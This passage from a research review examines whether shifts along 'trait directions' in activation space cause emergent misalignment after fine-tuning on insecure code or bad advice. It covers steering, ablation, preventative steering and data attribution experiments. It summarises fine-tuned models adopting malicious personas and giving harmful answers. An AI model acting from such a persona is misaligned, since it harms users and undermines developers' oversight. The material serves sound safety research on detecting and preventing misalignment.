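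These results suggest that a few thousand fine-tuning examples are unlikely to make an existing direction meaningless. But a direction can work for steering and still measure a trait poorly. If a direction has a cosine of 0.3 with the ideal one, adding it still pushes the model toward the trait, and the rest of what it adds may have little effect. When the same direction is used to measure the trait, any drift along its orthogonal component, which makes up 91% of its squared length, also changes the measurement. Moskvoretskii and colleagues therefore give better evidence that early directions can influence a trait than that they can measure it accurately.

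In some models, the standard method cannot find a direction for certain traits. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* applied it to 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. When a system prompt called for an evil persona, gpt-oss-20b refused to write the answers, so there were no evil answers to use in the subtraction. The method also failed for four more of the study's 19 general traits in gpt-oss-20b, but for none in Qwen3-8B.

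Despite this failure, gpt-oss-20b may have an internal representation of malice. The researchers obtained an evil direction from a related model, and adding it to the original had a substantial effect. However, fine-tuning had already changed that related model, and the researchers did not compare the direction with random ones. They also don't claim that it is the only or the complete direction for the trait.

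This leaves a gap in the evidence for the correlation, which is easiest to test on models that will play a malicious character, such as the small Qwen and Llama models in the 2025 study. A model with stricter safety training might drift differently, but the standard method may not produce the "evil" direction needed to test that model.

Fine-tuning may also alter how a model represents characters in general. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, asked Qwen3-235B to play 1,000 different characters and recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt. They did this for the original model, a version trained on insecure code and a version trained on secure code. They wanted to know how many directions it takes to describe the differences between characters, and measured this with the participation ratio:

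participation ratio = (Σ λ)² / Σ λ²

Each λ is the amount of variation along one of the main axes of the 1,000 activations. If four axes each have a variation of 1, the ratio is 16/4 = 4. If one axis has a variation of 10 and the other three have 1, the ratio is 169/103, or about 1.6, because most of the variation lies along a single axis.

At the final layer, the participation ratio was 10.5% lower in the insecure-code model than in the original, but only about 3.5% lower in the secure-code model. The characters had become less distinct. Moving all 1,000 activations by the same amount in the same direction would not change the ratio, because the calculation subtracts their average first. The trait shift depends only on averages, so it could be the same with or without this loss of variety.

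Behaviour showed signs of the same thing. Costa and Vicente had models answer a moral values questionnaire on a scale from 0 to 5 while playing 100 of the characters. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. Its answers to the same question in the same role also became less consistent.

Such a change could affect trait directions, which usually come from the difference between two instructed characters. If characters become less distinct, the difference between an evil persona and a harmless one may shrink or change direction, and a shift of 5 units may no longer mean the same thing as in the original model. The effect is probably small at the layers that matter here. Averaged over all 94 layers, the insecure-code model lost only about half a percentage point more than the secure-code model, and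 most trait directions are taken from layers well before the last. Costa and Vicente also trained only one model on each dataset.

Researchers could check this for a particular fine-tune by recomputing the trait direction in the fine-tuned model and comparing it with the original, before and after whitening. The shift is easier to interpret if the two vectors have about the same length and point the same way. Otherwise, part of what looks like movement along the trait direction may be a change in the direction itself.

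## Explanations of why the shift and the trait go together

A shift along a trait direction might not cause the change in behaviour, even if the direction keeps its meaning through fine-tuning and models that shift further along it show more of the trait. The shift could be a side effect of whatever does cause the change, or it could reflect the text the model has just written.

### Three causal structures

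In fine-tuning, the training data determine how the weights change, and the new weights produce different activations on the same prompt. The activations set the probability of each possible next token, and the program running the model picks one. The program then adds that token to the input, so it also affects later activations. The judge model receives only the finished text.

Trait shift and trait score can be correlated for three reasons. Fine-tuning may change behaviour through the shift, if later layers respond to it by making malicious or flattering words more likely. The new weights may instead produce the shift and the behaviour separately, so that a more heavily changed model has more of both. Or the weights may change the answers in some other way, and the activations then move along the trait direction because the model is processing its own malicious or flattering text.

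Adding the direction, removing it and holding the text fixed should have different effects in each case.

| Causal structure | Add the direction to the original model | Remove it from the fine-tuned model | Give both models the same text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shift carries the change | The trait appears | The trait weakens | The shift remains |
| The weights cause shift and behaviour separately | No more effect than a random direction | No more effect than a random direction | The shift remains |
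| The shift reflects the text | No more effect than a random direction | No more effect than a random direction | The shift disappears |

Real results are harder to interpret than the table suggests. Adding a direction to a model's activations shows only that the direction can produce the trait. A hot bath can raise body temperature, but most fevers have another cause. Similarly, a fine-tuned model may have acquired its trait without using the direction.

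Removal comes closer to the question, but ablation usually takes away more than fine-tuning added. Suppose the average component along the direction is 7 in the original model and 12 in the fine-tuned one, so the shift is 5. Ablation reduces the component to 0, and the behaviour may change because the model needed the original 7. Subtracting only the 5 is a better test, and it gives an estimate of how much of the change in behaviour depends on the shift:

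share = (fine-tuned score − score after subtracting the shift) / (fine-tuned score − original score)

If the three scores were 80, 45 and 10, the share would be 35/70, or one half, and the other half would have come through other routes. Adding or removing such directions changes behaviour in several models, though often only partly.

Drake and Eberstadt measured drift on fixed probes and still found a positive shift after LoRA training on insecure code, so changes in the text can't fully explain that shift. But in the student's lightly trained sycophancy model, the new text accounted for the entire increase. More than one explanation can also apply to the same model. For example, a small shift may make the first sentence slightly malicious, and processing that sentence may then increase the shift.

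### A constant push

Training changes a model's weights, but a trait direction is in activation space, so it isn't obvious how training could move a model along one. Beckmann and Butlin suggest in a footnote that fine-tuning can in effect add the same vector to the activations on every forward pass (each run of the model that produces a token). If that vector is a multiple of a trait direction, fine-tuning is equivalent to steering. They cite no source or experiment for this, but the algebra of a rank-1 adapter shows when it would be true.

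For an input x, a rank-1 adapter adds s · B · (A · x) to a matrix's output. B is a fixed vector, and A · x is a single number that depends on the input. Write x as μ + e, where μ is the average input and e is whatever is particular to this token. Then

s · B · (A · x) = s · B · (A · μ) + s · B · (A · e)

The first term is the same for every token. If A · μ is 5 and A · e typically varies by 0.5, the adapter pushes the activations in the same direction and by nearly the same amount on every token. When the matrix writes directly into the running total of activations, this is very close to steering.

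A perfectly constant push, however, couldn't produce a trait that appears only after a trigger, so the triggered models that Su and colleagues trained must have learned to make the change depend on the prompt. The constant-push explanation also fits some full fine-tuning poorly. Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned a model on bad medical advice, then kept only the largest components of its weight changes. Misalignment rose steadily as they kept more components, whereas a constant push needs only one per matrix.

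Beckmann and Butlin argue that moving along a trait direction only gives access to answers the model could already produce, and they use the constant vector to support this claim. They therefore call trait directions "gateway features". For example, a model trained on insecure code may say it would invite Hitler to dinner, although the training examples contain nothing about dinner guests. Their account would explain how an adapter with few trainable parameters can change answers on so many subjects.

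As further evidence, they cite Gilg and colleagues (2026), who found a direction that represents how much a model prefers a task. In the ordinary assistant, this direction responds strongly to creative writing and weakly to writing a phishing email, but in the evil persona it responds strongly to phishing. The persona therefore seems to change how the model uses representations it already has. But a change spread over many directions could have the same effect, and the gateway idea doesn't explain why training on code would move a model toward malice.

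### A hidden character

Su and colleagues attribute the breadth of the change to a hidden variable they call character, a lasting disposition that affects answers on every subject. They use "persona" only for what a user sees when the disposition is active. A model can therefore have a malicious character and still behave like an ordinary assistant until a trigger appears.

Their main evidence compares models trained on incorrect advice with models trained on answers written in an evil character. The first group had almost no misalignment but lost accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The second group became clearly more misaligned and kept its accuracy, so broad misbehaviour doesn't require damaged knowledge. The traits also carried over between health, careers and car maintenance, although malice did so less strongly than sycophancy and hallucination.

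It is not surprising, though, that a model trained on openly malicious answers writes malicious answers elsewhere. The near-zero result for incorrect advice also contrasts with the 22% misalignment that Drake and Eberstadt found after training on bad medical advice. But the datasets and models differed, and Su and colleagues used a narrow definition that excludes merely wrong or rude answers.

A hidden character would also leave the causal question open. If c is a model's character, then

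trait shift = k · c + noise

trait score = m · c + noise

where k and m are constants. The two quantities will correlate whether or not the shift influences the answers. If later layers detect the character through the trait direction, the shift carries the change. If the model stores the character elsewhere and the direction moves along with it, the shift is like a thermometer reading, which is useful for prediction but can't warm the room. Su and colleagues favour the view that such directions actively shape behaviour, but their own measurements show only an association.

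It is also unclear whether one variable is enough. Nadaf compared the activation shifts of three models trained on bad medical, risky financial and extreme sports advice. After removing a component common to all three, the shifts still agreed closely, with a score of 0.90 compared with 0.11 for matched random adapters, which suggests one shared character. But Drake and Eberstadt found that the misalignment directions from these kinds of data had little in common after whitening. Nadaf used the whole difference between fine-tuned and original models, while Drake and Eberstadt used the difference between misaligned and aligned answers. Models can shift in similar ways overall and still differ in what separates their misaligned answers from their aligned ones.

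### Inference about the author, or a by-product

Nadaf gives two explanations of why training on one subject changes a disposition that applies to all subjects. On the inference account, the training data are evidence about who wrote them. Pretraining on text by many people has given the model some representation of different kinds of author, and competent but harmful answers make a reckless author more likely. That representation affects everything the model writes, so the change appears on every subject.

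A simple calculation illustrates the idea, although training doesn't literally perform it. Let L be how many times likelier a reckless author is than a careful one to write a given example. After n independent examples,

odds of a reckless author = starting odds × Lⁿ

If the starting odds are 1 to 99 and L is 3, five examples raise the odds to 243 to 99, or about 2.5 to 1. If the user asks for insecure code for a security course, a careful author would be just as likely to supply it, so L is 1 and the odds don't change. This would explain the original finding that the educational version of the code caused much less misalignment.

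The by-product account, which Nadaf calls accumulation, does not involve authors. Training moves the weights in whatever directions reduce the loss on the narrow task, and some of those directions also happen to affect unrelated behaviour.

The inference account requires the model to have a representation of authors that works across subjects before fine-tuning. Nadaf found something like this. The contrast between a reckless and a cautious speaker gave similar sets of directions in four unrelated subjects, with an average overlap of 0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.00078 for random sets. Directions for writing style overlapped more, at 0.801, but about 82% of what the speaker directions shared lay outside the shared style directions. The model therefore had the necessary representation, though that doesn't prove training used it.

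Nadaf also tested the accounts by spreading a fixed amount of bad data, 230,447 tokens, over four subjects. If the data are evidence about an author, recklessness on four subjects should be stronger evidence than recklessness on one. Training one adapter on all four subjects raised the average log probability of misaligned answers by 128.2 natural-log units. Training four separate adapters, each on its own share of the data, and then adding them together raised it by 115.6. The difference suggests that learning the subjects together strengthened the effect.

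The result gives only modest support, however. A harmless mixture of the same size and variety raised the measure by 115.2, about 90% as much as the harmful one. The gain over the separate adapters was 12.6, well short of the threshold of 44.1 Nadaf had set in advance. When the measure also accounted for aligned answers, the jointly trained adapter did worse than the combined ones by 9.2. After training on four subjects, 26.9% of written answers were misaligned, compared with an average of 15.4% after training on one, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15).

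A strong version of the inference account fared worse. It implies that the original model can move along the persona directions at almost no cost, which would make its character easy to change. Near a minimum, a loss typically grows as

c · tᵏ

where t is the distance moved and c is a constant. An ordinary minimum has k = 2, while a higher k means an unusually flat bottom. Nadaf measured k = 2.001 along persona directions in the space of weights and 2.002 along random ones. The persona directions were also about seven times as steeply curved as the random ones, so moving along them is more costly.

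Nadaf still favours the inference account, partly because of experiments that add and remove the persona directions, but concedes that most of the movement toward misaligned answers also occurs under harmless training. That movement and the drift shared by different fine-tunes of one model both fit the by-product account. Both accounts may therefore be partly right, with a small change specific to the author on top of a larger one that almost any training would cause.

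### A cheap way to fit the data

Drake and Eberstadt propose that the effect of LoRA rank comes from a shortcut that lowers the training loss. The original model already has a persona that is somewhat inclined to write insecure code, so when an adapter has too little capacity to learn the task itself, moving toward that persona is an easy way to fit the data.

They tested this by pushing the activations a little toward the persona and measuring how the training loss changed. Before fine-tuning, the slope on insecure code was −0.52, so the push made the training answers more probable. A random direction gave a slope of about zero. After full fine-tuning the slope was only −0.004, which suggests that the persona had stopped being useful.

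Full fine-tuning also doesn't seem to produce the persona early and remove it later. After 11 training steps, only 6 of 800 answers were misaligned, although most answers were still prose rather than code. No checkpoint had a higher rate of misaligned answers, but the rate of insecure code rose from 3.1% at step 11 to 13.9% by step 67.

The shortcut and inference accounts overlap because both require a negative slope. Loss is lower when the model assigns the training answers a higher probability, so a negative slope means that the misaligned persona is a likelier author of those answers. The accounts differ over capacity, since the inference account gives no obvious reason why a model with more trainable weights should respond less to the same evidence.

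The secure-code control is the main difficulty for the shortcut account. The slope on secure code was −0.37, about 70% as steep as on insecure code, yet LoRA training on secure code left the drift cosine at zero. A negative slope therefore isn't enough to predict that a model will move toward the persona. More capacity also doesn't always reduce misalignment, since Nghiem and colleagues found more of it at higher LoRA ranks in their smaller models.

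Bad medical advice causes misalignment under full fine-tuning too, where a shortcut should be unnecessary. Drake and Eberstadt therefore propose a second route, in which some data lie so close to misalignment in the model's representations that fitting them leads directly to misalignment, whatever the capacity. This explanation covers more cases but is harder to test, because their direct measure of distance distinguished the datasets poorly. To reconcile their results with GPT-4o, which full fine-tuning on insecure code did misalign, they hypothesize that insecure code lies closer to misalignment in that model, but they can't measure the distance there.

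### Tracing the shift to training examples

A developer who finds a shift toward malice will want to know which training examples to delete. The shift can't tell them, because it is one number for the whole training run. Kowal and colleagues developed a method, Concept Influence, that estimates how much each example contributes to a model's projection onto a trait direction:

influence of an example = g_v · H⁻¹ · g_z

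Here g_z is the gradient that shows how to change the weights to make the example's answer more probable. H describes how the training loss curves, and multiplying g_z by the inverse of H estimates how the final weights would change if the example counted slightly more. The gradient g_v shows how the projection on a test answer depends on the weights. The whole formula estimates how far the example pushes the model along the trait direction.

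To check the estimates, Kowal and colleagues mixed harmful and harmless examples in equal parts, ranked them by estimated influence, and retrained models on selected portions. Removing the most influential examples substantially reduced the trait. Training on only the top 10% to 20% could produce a more malicious model than training on everything. With insecure code, training on the full mixture gave an evil score of about 1, and training on the selected examples gave a score roughly ten times higher.

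A faster method projects each training answer onto the trait direction without calculating gradients. It took 57 seconds per 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 for Concept Influence. It gave the best results on a real set of human-written conversations, where keeping only 5% of the data preserved the gain in following instructions and lowered the evil score from about 2.3 to 0.8. But on wrong solutions to mathematics problems, it sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples. A wrong sum doesn't read as malicious, so its projection does little to identify it as harmful, even if training on it makes a model worse.

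Kowal and colleagues changed the data and retrained, so they have good evidence that particular examples cause the trait. But the same examples could produce the shift and the behaviour separately, rather than causing the behaviour through the shift. Measuring the trait shift in each retrained model would help distinguish these possibilities. If removing some examples reduced the trait but left the shift unchanged, those examples could hardly have caused the trait through the shift.

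### Training a model against its own beliefs

Training a model on wrong answers can misalign it even when the answers contain no malice. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that the harm comes from training the model to assert what it still represents as false. They test whether it still represents the answers as false by using probes and the probabilities it assigns to multiple-choice answers.

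In arithmetic, trivia, cooking and sports, the less probability the original model gave to the wrong answers, the more misaligned it became after training on them. The correlation was above 0.8 in every domain on the standard questions for emergent misalignment, though each domain had only a handful of training sets. Measuring this probability requires only the original model, so it could be used to predict misalignment before training. After training, the models wrote wrong answers to new questions but still gave the right answers a higher probability in multiple-choice tests.

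The experiment with recent news facts compared models that believed the same falsehood to different degrees. Each falsehood had two training sets, one made by instructing a model to assert it and one describing a world in which it was true. The models trained on the second set accepted the falsehood more fully and were less misaligned for 11 of the 12 facts.

Neither set looked dangerous before training. A safety classifier flagged at most 2.2% of the examples in any of these false datasets, and GPT-4o flagged at most 1.2%. When projected onto trait directions, both sets scored higher for hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness than true versions of the same material. But the two sets scored about the same, so the projections did not predict that one would cause more misalignment. These projections came from running the training data through the original model, and the activation shifts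 of the fine-tuned models might have separated the two sets better.

But belief may not be the cause. A simple classifier based on word counts could tell the two sets apart, so differences in wording might have affected both belief and misalignment. The researchers could test this by teaching a model to accept a false claim and then training it on the instructed set. If that model became less misaligned than one that still represented the claim as false, wording couldn't explain the difference, because both models would have had the same final training data.

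The belief results fit the inference account. A false statement is evidence of a dishonest character only if the speaker believes it is false. If models generalise in this way, the same dataset could shift one model toward dishonesty and leave another almost unchanged, depending on what each represented as true before fine-tuning.

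## Experiments that add or remove the direction

If the shift along a trait direction causes the change in behaviour, adding the direction to a model that has not been fine-tuned should produce the trait, and removing it from a fine-tuned model should weaken the trait. Nadaf and Drake and Eberstadt ran both tests on emergent misalignment, and also intervened on the direction during fine-tuning. Adding the direction made models misbehave, and removing it after fine-tuning reduced misbehaviour by between a third and a half. The results from intervening during training are harder to interpret, because removing the direction throughout training prevented misalignment completely in one model, but steering another model away from it doubled the rate of misaligned answers.

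### Adding the direction to an untouched model

Nadaf steered Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, without any fine-tuning, at layers 18, 24 and 30. The direction at each layer came from the contrast between a reckless and a cautious speaker. At every token, the activation h at each of these layers became

h + α · s · u

where u is the direction scaled to length 1, s is the typical length of an activation at that layer, and α is the dose. At a dose of 0.3, the added vector is 30% as long as a typical activation. A judge model graded 700 answers at each dose.

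| Dose | Misaligned, persona direction | Coherent, persona direction | Misaligned, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 0.3% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.20 | 5.6% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 19.8% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.30 | 45.4% | 98.1% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 5.4% | 4.7% | 1.6% |

At a dose of 0.3, the steered model gave misaligned answers more often than a model that Nadaf had fine-tuned on risky financial advice, whose rate was 27.7%. The steered model's rate falls at 0.5 only because few of its answers are coherent at that dose, and 87% of the coherent ones are misaligned. The peak rate, at 0.3, depends on the counting method. It is 58.3% if every answer has equal weight and answers close to the subject of the fine-tuning data are included.

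On this curve, the rate barely changes between 0 and 0.15 but rises by 40 percentage points between 0.2 and 0.3. If fine-tuned models respond to a shift in the same way, a straight line fitted to shifts and trait scores would predict those scores poorly. A developer could see a shift double with no change in behaviour, then see a much smaller increase produce a badly misaligned model.

The random direction is a fairly weak control because later layers may hardly respond to it, and Nadaf used only one. A direction for something else the model represents, such as a writing style, would be a stronger control. Drake and Eberstadt included such a control in a separate experiment.

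In a test called a transplant, a misalignment direction from one fine-tuned checkpoint of Qwen2.5-32B was added to another model that shared only its pretraining. The second model never had the harmful training, so its behaviour can't be left over from it. Across directions from three training runs, an average of 2.83% of answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. With 800 answers per run, that is about 68 misaligned answers against 26. In a larger test of one direction, the rate was 3.55%, compared with 0.90% for a random direction, 0.55% without steering and 0.38% for a direction representing sentiment.

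The effect is small but specific to the misalignment direction, and it appeared on all eight test questions. Drake and Eberstadt left out the run that produced almost no misaligned answers, because there were too few to compute a direction. The average therefore covers only runs in which fine-tuning produced enough misaligned answers to compute one.

It is less clear which models respond to the direction. In one part of the paper, Drake and Eberstadt report that steering the base model mostly damages its coherence, and they conclude that a model needs chat training to express the persona. But in a later test with recalibrated doses, the base model became misaligned and two chat-trained models resisted. These results are hard to reconcile, but they at least mean that the same added vector can affect two closely related models quite differently.

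### What steering leaves open

Steering can show that a direction produces a trait, but not that fine-tuning produced the trait in the same way. This is especially true of Nadaf's experiment, because its directions come from system prompts that describe the speaker as reckless. Adding such a direction may largely recreate the effect of the prompt, and the fact that a prompt can make a model reckless doesn't show that fine-tuning works by inserting a hidden system prompt.

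Another difficulty is that an effect produced by a large added shift may not occur with a smaller one. To explain a fine-tuned model's behaviour, an experiment would have to add the shift that fine-tuning caused, in the same layers, and measure how much of the behaviour appeared. If fine-tuning on financial advice had moved the activations by only 0.1 on Nadaf's scale, for example, the shift alone could not account for a misalignment rate of 27.7%, because steering at that strength produced no misaligned answers.

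A small, informal experiment on Qwen2.5-7B came closer to this comparison. It used the activation drift itself as the direction, calculated as the average activations of a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice minus those of the original model. Adding this direction to the original model at one layer lowered its preference for safe over unsafe options on a multiple-choice test from 25.1 to −0.2 on a logarithmic scale, which suggests that the direction removed the preference. Adding a random direction of the same size lowered it only to 19.9.

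The model's written answers changed much less than the probabilities it gave to supplied answers. On 15 medical questions, the original model gave 14 safe answers and no unsafe ones. It gave 9 safe and 2 unsafe answers with the drift direction added, and 12 safe and 1 unsafe with the random direction. The remaining answers were borderline. Fifteen questions and one training run are too few to settle much, and the added vector was half the length of a typical activation, far more than fine-tuning is likely to have added along that direction. Still, the experiment suggests that measuring behaviour by the probabilities of supplied answers can overstate how much a model's writing has changed.

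A study of chat personas gives another minor example of internal similarity without similar behaviour. A language model stores intermediate results from earlier tokens in a key-value cache, which it uses to generate each new token. In *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) replaced parts of this cache in Llama-3.1-8B. They instructed the model to speak as a deadpan nurse, but took the replacement parts from a run in which it spoke as an anxious student.

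Sun and colleagues then measured how far the activations at layer 28 had moved from the nurse toward the student, and counted phrases typical of the student, such as "um" and "oh no".

| Layers with a replaced cache | Shift toward the student | Student phrases per 100 words |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 20 | 3.83 | 15.5 |
| 21 to 31 | 4.09 | 10.5 |
| All | 3.96 | 24.8 |

The shifts were nearly equal, but one version used more than twice as many student phrases as another. The version with only the middle layers replaced kept a varied vocabulary, while the other two often produced repetitive text. In a further test, the nurse and student runs processed exactly the same tokens. Replacing all layers then gave a larger shift than replacing the late ones (2.83 compared with 2.42) but only about a third as many student phrases.

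This evidence comes from one model, one pair of personas and ten answers per condition, each up to 50 tokens long. Counting hesitations is also a crude way to measure character, because a model may hesitate more when its text is becoming incoherent. The results still give some support for using activation shifts to predict character, since the activations and the text both indicated the same closer persona in all six conditions. They matched much less well on how strongly the model expressed that persona.

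### Removing it from a finished model

Removing the direction is the more relevant test for a model that already has the trait. Drake and Eberstadt did this with their 32-billion-parameter chat model after full fine-tuning on bad medical advice. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers often enough for a reduction to be visible. They computed a misalignment direction from the model's own answers and removed the activations' component along it at the most effective band of layers. Misaligned answers fell from 21.4% to 9.8%, with no loss of coherence. Removing a random direction left the rate at about 22%.

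Removing the direction computed from insecure-code models did not reduce the misalignment. This fits the earlier finding that the misalignment directions from different datasets have little in common.

Ablation at every layer lowered the rate of misaligned answers to 3.1%, but it also made the model somewhat less coherent. This stronger result is harder to interpret because a less coherent model has fewer chances to give an answer that counts as misaligned.

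Nadaf ran a similar test on the 14-billion-parameter model that had learned risky financial advice. Removing up to four persona directions at each of three layers while the model wrote its answers reduced misalignment by 36% (95% interval 17% to 52%). Removing a random subspace had no such effect (−1.6%). The 36% reduction is smaller than Drake and Eberstadt's 54%, but Nadaf computed the directions before fine-tuning, so they could not simply reflect what was unusual about the model's misaligned answers.

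In both cases, some of the misbehaviour depends on the direction, but much of it remains after the direction is removed. The remaining misbehaviour might depend on other directions, or later layers might rebuild what the intervention removed. Nadaf says the measurement can't show whether the misbehaviour has other routes or the intervention was too weak.

These percentages also don't measure how much of the behaviour comes from the *shift*. Ablation sets the component along the direction to zero, which can remove more or less than fine-tuning added. If the original model's component is −3, on the cautious side, and fine-tuning moves it to +5, ablation undoes only 5 of the 8 units that fine-tuning added and may understate the importance of the shift.

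### Removing it throughout training

Nadaf's most striking result comes from taking the persona directions away while the model learns. During fine-tuning on the financial advice, the activation h at layers 18, 24 and 30 was replaced on every forward pass by

h − Q · Qᵀ · h

where the columns of Q are the persona directions at that layer. Multiplying by Qᵀ measures how far the activation extends along each direction, and multiplying by Q turns those measurements back into a vector, which is then subtracted. The activation keeps everything else. After training, Nadaf switched this off and tested the model as it would normally run.

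The intervention reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero out of 2,100, over three training runs and 83 groups of questions. Removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions left the rate at 27.5%. The rate was also zero when Nadaf first took out the part of the persona directions that overlapped with a direction for the ordinary assistant character, so general damage to that character probably doesn't explain the result.

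However, the model no longer gave reckless financial advice either. Its rate of answering financial questions in the trained manner fell from 90.2% to 0%, far beyond the maximum loss of 5 percentage points that Nadaf had set in advance. This makes the result much less informative. Reckless financial advice may be an expression of the reckless persona, so that blocking the persona also blocks the advice. Or the model, unable to represent a bad character of any kind, may have failed to learn from the data, in which case we can't tell whether the narrow lesson would have spread.

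A control with harmless data kept its trained behaviour completely, but this does not rule out a general failure to learn because, as Nadaf points out, the measure of trained behaviour uses the same alignment scale as the measure of misalignment. Anything that raises alignment in general will make a harmless model appear to keep its trained behaviour and a harmful one appear to lose it. Testing whether the model could still write as a bad adviser on request would have helped, but Nadaf did not run that test on this model.

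The random control also has a weakness, because it matches the number of dimensions removed but not how much the model uses them. Random directions in a space of 5,120 dimensions carry very little of a typical activation, while the persona directions carry considerably more. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of removing the persona directions from the effect of removing any directions the model relies on heavily.

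Drake and Eberstadt tried the same kind of intervention with LoRA on insecure code and kept more of the trained behaviour. They removed a single misalignment direction during training and switched the intervention off for testing. The resulting model gave misaligned answers 1.6% of the time and wrote insecure code 8.0% of the time. When they removed a random direction instead, the rates were 4.4% and 10.4%. The model may still have been able to learn to write insecure code because doing so doesn't require a reckless manner of speaking.

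These figures come from one training run per condition. One of the ordinary LoRA runs produced almost no misalignment by chance, so more runs would be needed to show how much of the reduction came from the intervention. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) had earlier obtained a larger effect with a similar technique. According to Drake and Eberstadt, their technique cut misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in the code-specialised Qwen model and about sixfold in a Mistral model. Nadaf notes that it needs directions from a model that has already become misaligned, so such a model must be trained before the technique can be used to protect another.

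Removing the direction during training tests whether the trait can form without it, whereas removing it afterwards tests whether the finished model still behaves badly without it. In Nadaf's experiments, removal during training prevented all of the misalignment, but removal afterwards eliminated only about a third. The direction can therefore have a strong role in training while the shift has only a modest role in the finished model's answers.

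### Blocking or editing the weights

The previous experiments interfere with activations. Nadaf also tried to stop the weights from learning to write along the persona directions. Some matrices in a language model add their output directly to the running total of activations, and Nadaf trained LoRA adapters on just those matrices. At each training step, a filter removed the part of the update that would have changed their output along the persona directions:

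filtered update = update − U · Uᵀ · update

where the columns of U are the persona directions from all three layers together. This had no effect. The filtered model gave 26.6% misaligned answers and the unfiltered one 26.7%. The filtered model also gave reckless financial advice in 81.9% of cases, roughly as often as without the filter.

The result is a problem for the idea that fine-tuning in effect adds a constant trait vector to the activations. If the adapters produced misalignment by writing that vector directly, preventing them from writing it should have reduced the misalignment, so they must have produced it another way. They could write something different, which the existing weights of later layers convert into a shift along the persona directions. That shift could still cause the behaviour. Measuring the trait shift in the filtered model would test this. A large shift would support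 the indirect explanation, while a shift near zero in a model with 26.6% misaligned answers would be strong evidence that misalignment doesn't require the shift.

Nadaf also ran the opposite experiment, in which the filter kept only the part of each update along the persona directions. The model then gave misaligned answers in 11.5% of cases and reckless financial advice in 50.7%. Training only along these directions can therefore produce some misalignment, but less than unrestricted training does.

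The activation filter was fully effective and the weight filter had no effect, but this does not show that the disposition lies in the activations, because the experiments also differed in their adapters. The adapters covered seven kinds of matrix in the activation experiment and only two in the weight experiment. Nadaf therefore compares each filter only with its own control.

Editing the weights after training was no more successful. Nadaf tried three edits.

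One edit subtracted the persona component from the weight changes of three published misaligned models. This did not reduce their misalignment, which is unsurprising because the component made up only 0.3% of the total weight change. Another edit was meant to remove the disposition to behave badly but keep the ability to portray a bad character when asked, and the ability declined at least as much as the disposition.

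The last edit removed the persona directions from the output of the matrices that write to the running total. To test whether the persona was gone, Nadaf steered the edited model along the original directions. The preference for misaligned answers began to rise at the same dose as before, 0.15, and then rose slightly faster. If the edit had removed whatever responds to those directions, a larger dose should have been necessary. Nadaf also recomputed the persona directions in the edited model and found about 97% of them inside the space that the edit was meant to clear, so the model still distinguished a reckless speaker from a cautious one in almost the same way.

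Despite these failures, a different weight edit could still work. All three edits located the persona in the weights by the same simple method, and the resulting weight directions overlap with the misalignment direction about as much as expected by chance, so the edits probably missed their target. Nadaf also measured their effects through the probabilities of supplied answers, without having a judge grade new text, and such probabilities can be misleading, as the informal medical experiment showed.

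Directions taken from actual weight changes did slightly better. Nadaf found a small set of weight directions shared by the published misaligned models and prevented a new fine-tune from using them. This lowered the preference for misaligned answers by 0.54, compared with 0.15 for a random set. The evidence is borderline, with a p-value of 0.033 or 0.052 depending on whether prompts are counted individually or in related groups, and the rate of misaligned written answers fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%. The restriction also greatly reduced the model's ability to portray a bad character on request, while the random one did not, so the intervention again failed to separate a tendency to misbehave from the capacity to represent misbehaviour.

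### Steering away made the trait stronger

Drake and Eberstadt found that pushing activations away from misalignment during training increased misbehaviour, although one might expect this to reduce it if a shift toward misalignment causes misbehaviour. They fully fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad medical advice while subtracting a multiple of its misalignment direction from the activations. They repeated this with three training seeds, using a new random direction as the control each time.

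| Steering during training | Misaligned answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 24.2% |
| Away from misalignment | 49.7% |
| Random direction of the same size | 15.5% to 19.4% |

The increase was between 23 and 27 percentage points with every seed, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. The random directions either lowered the rate or left it unchanged, so the increase is not a general effect of disturbing the activations.

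Drake and Eberstadt explain the increase as compensation. To fit the bad advice, the model needs a certain amount of the misaligned persona in its activations. Subtracting from that amount during training causes the weights to adjust to supply more, and the surplus remains when the subtraction stops.

A simple version of the account makes the logic clear. Let a be the component along the misalignment direction that best fits the data, and let c be what the steering adds. Training then makes the weights supply the difference:

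w = a − c

After training, the steering is removed and only w remains. If a is 5, training without steering gives w = 5. Steering away from the trait by 4 during training (c = −4) gives w = 9, while steering toward it by 4 (c = +4) gives w = 1.

The rates in the first training run rise roughly as this formula suggests, from 24.0% without steering to 37.8% after steering away from misalignment at a strength of 2 and 51.2% at a strength of 4. Three points from one run are weak evidence for a linear relationship. The account also implies that, once the steering is switched off, the model steered away from misalignment during training should have a larger shift toward it than the model trained without steering, which is easy to check. If the shift were larger, the experiment would be among the better evidence that the shift influences behaviour in fine-tuned models, because the researchers would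 have changed the shift without changing the training data.

The same formula explains why Chen and colleagues could prevent a trait by adding its direction during fine-tuning, which is usually called preventative steering. Drake and Eberstadt describe the added vector as canceling the pressure on the model to move in that direction. Because the steering already supplies the shift needed to fit the data, the weights need to change little to produce it. Once the steering stops, the trait is weaker than it would have been after fine-tuning without steering.

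Adding a trait direction to a finished model's activations strengthens the trait, but adding the same direction during training can leave the model with less of it.

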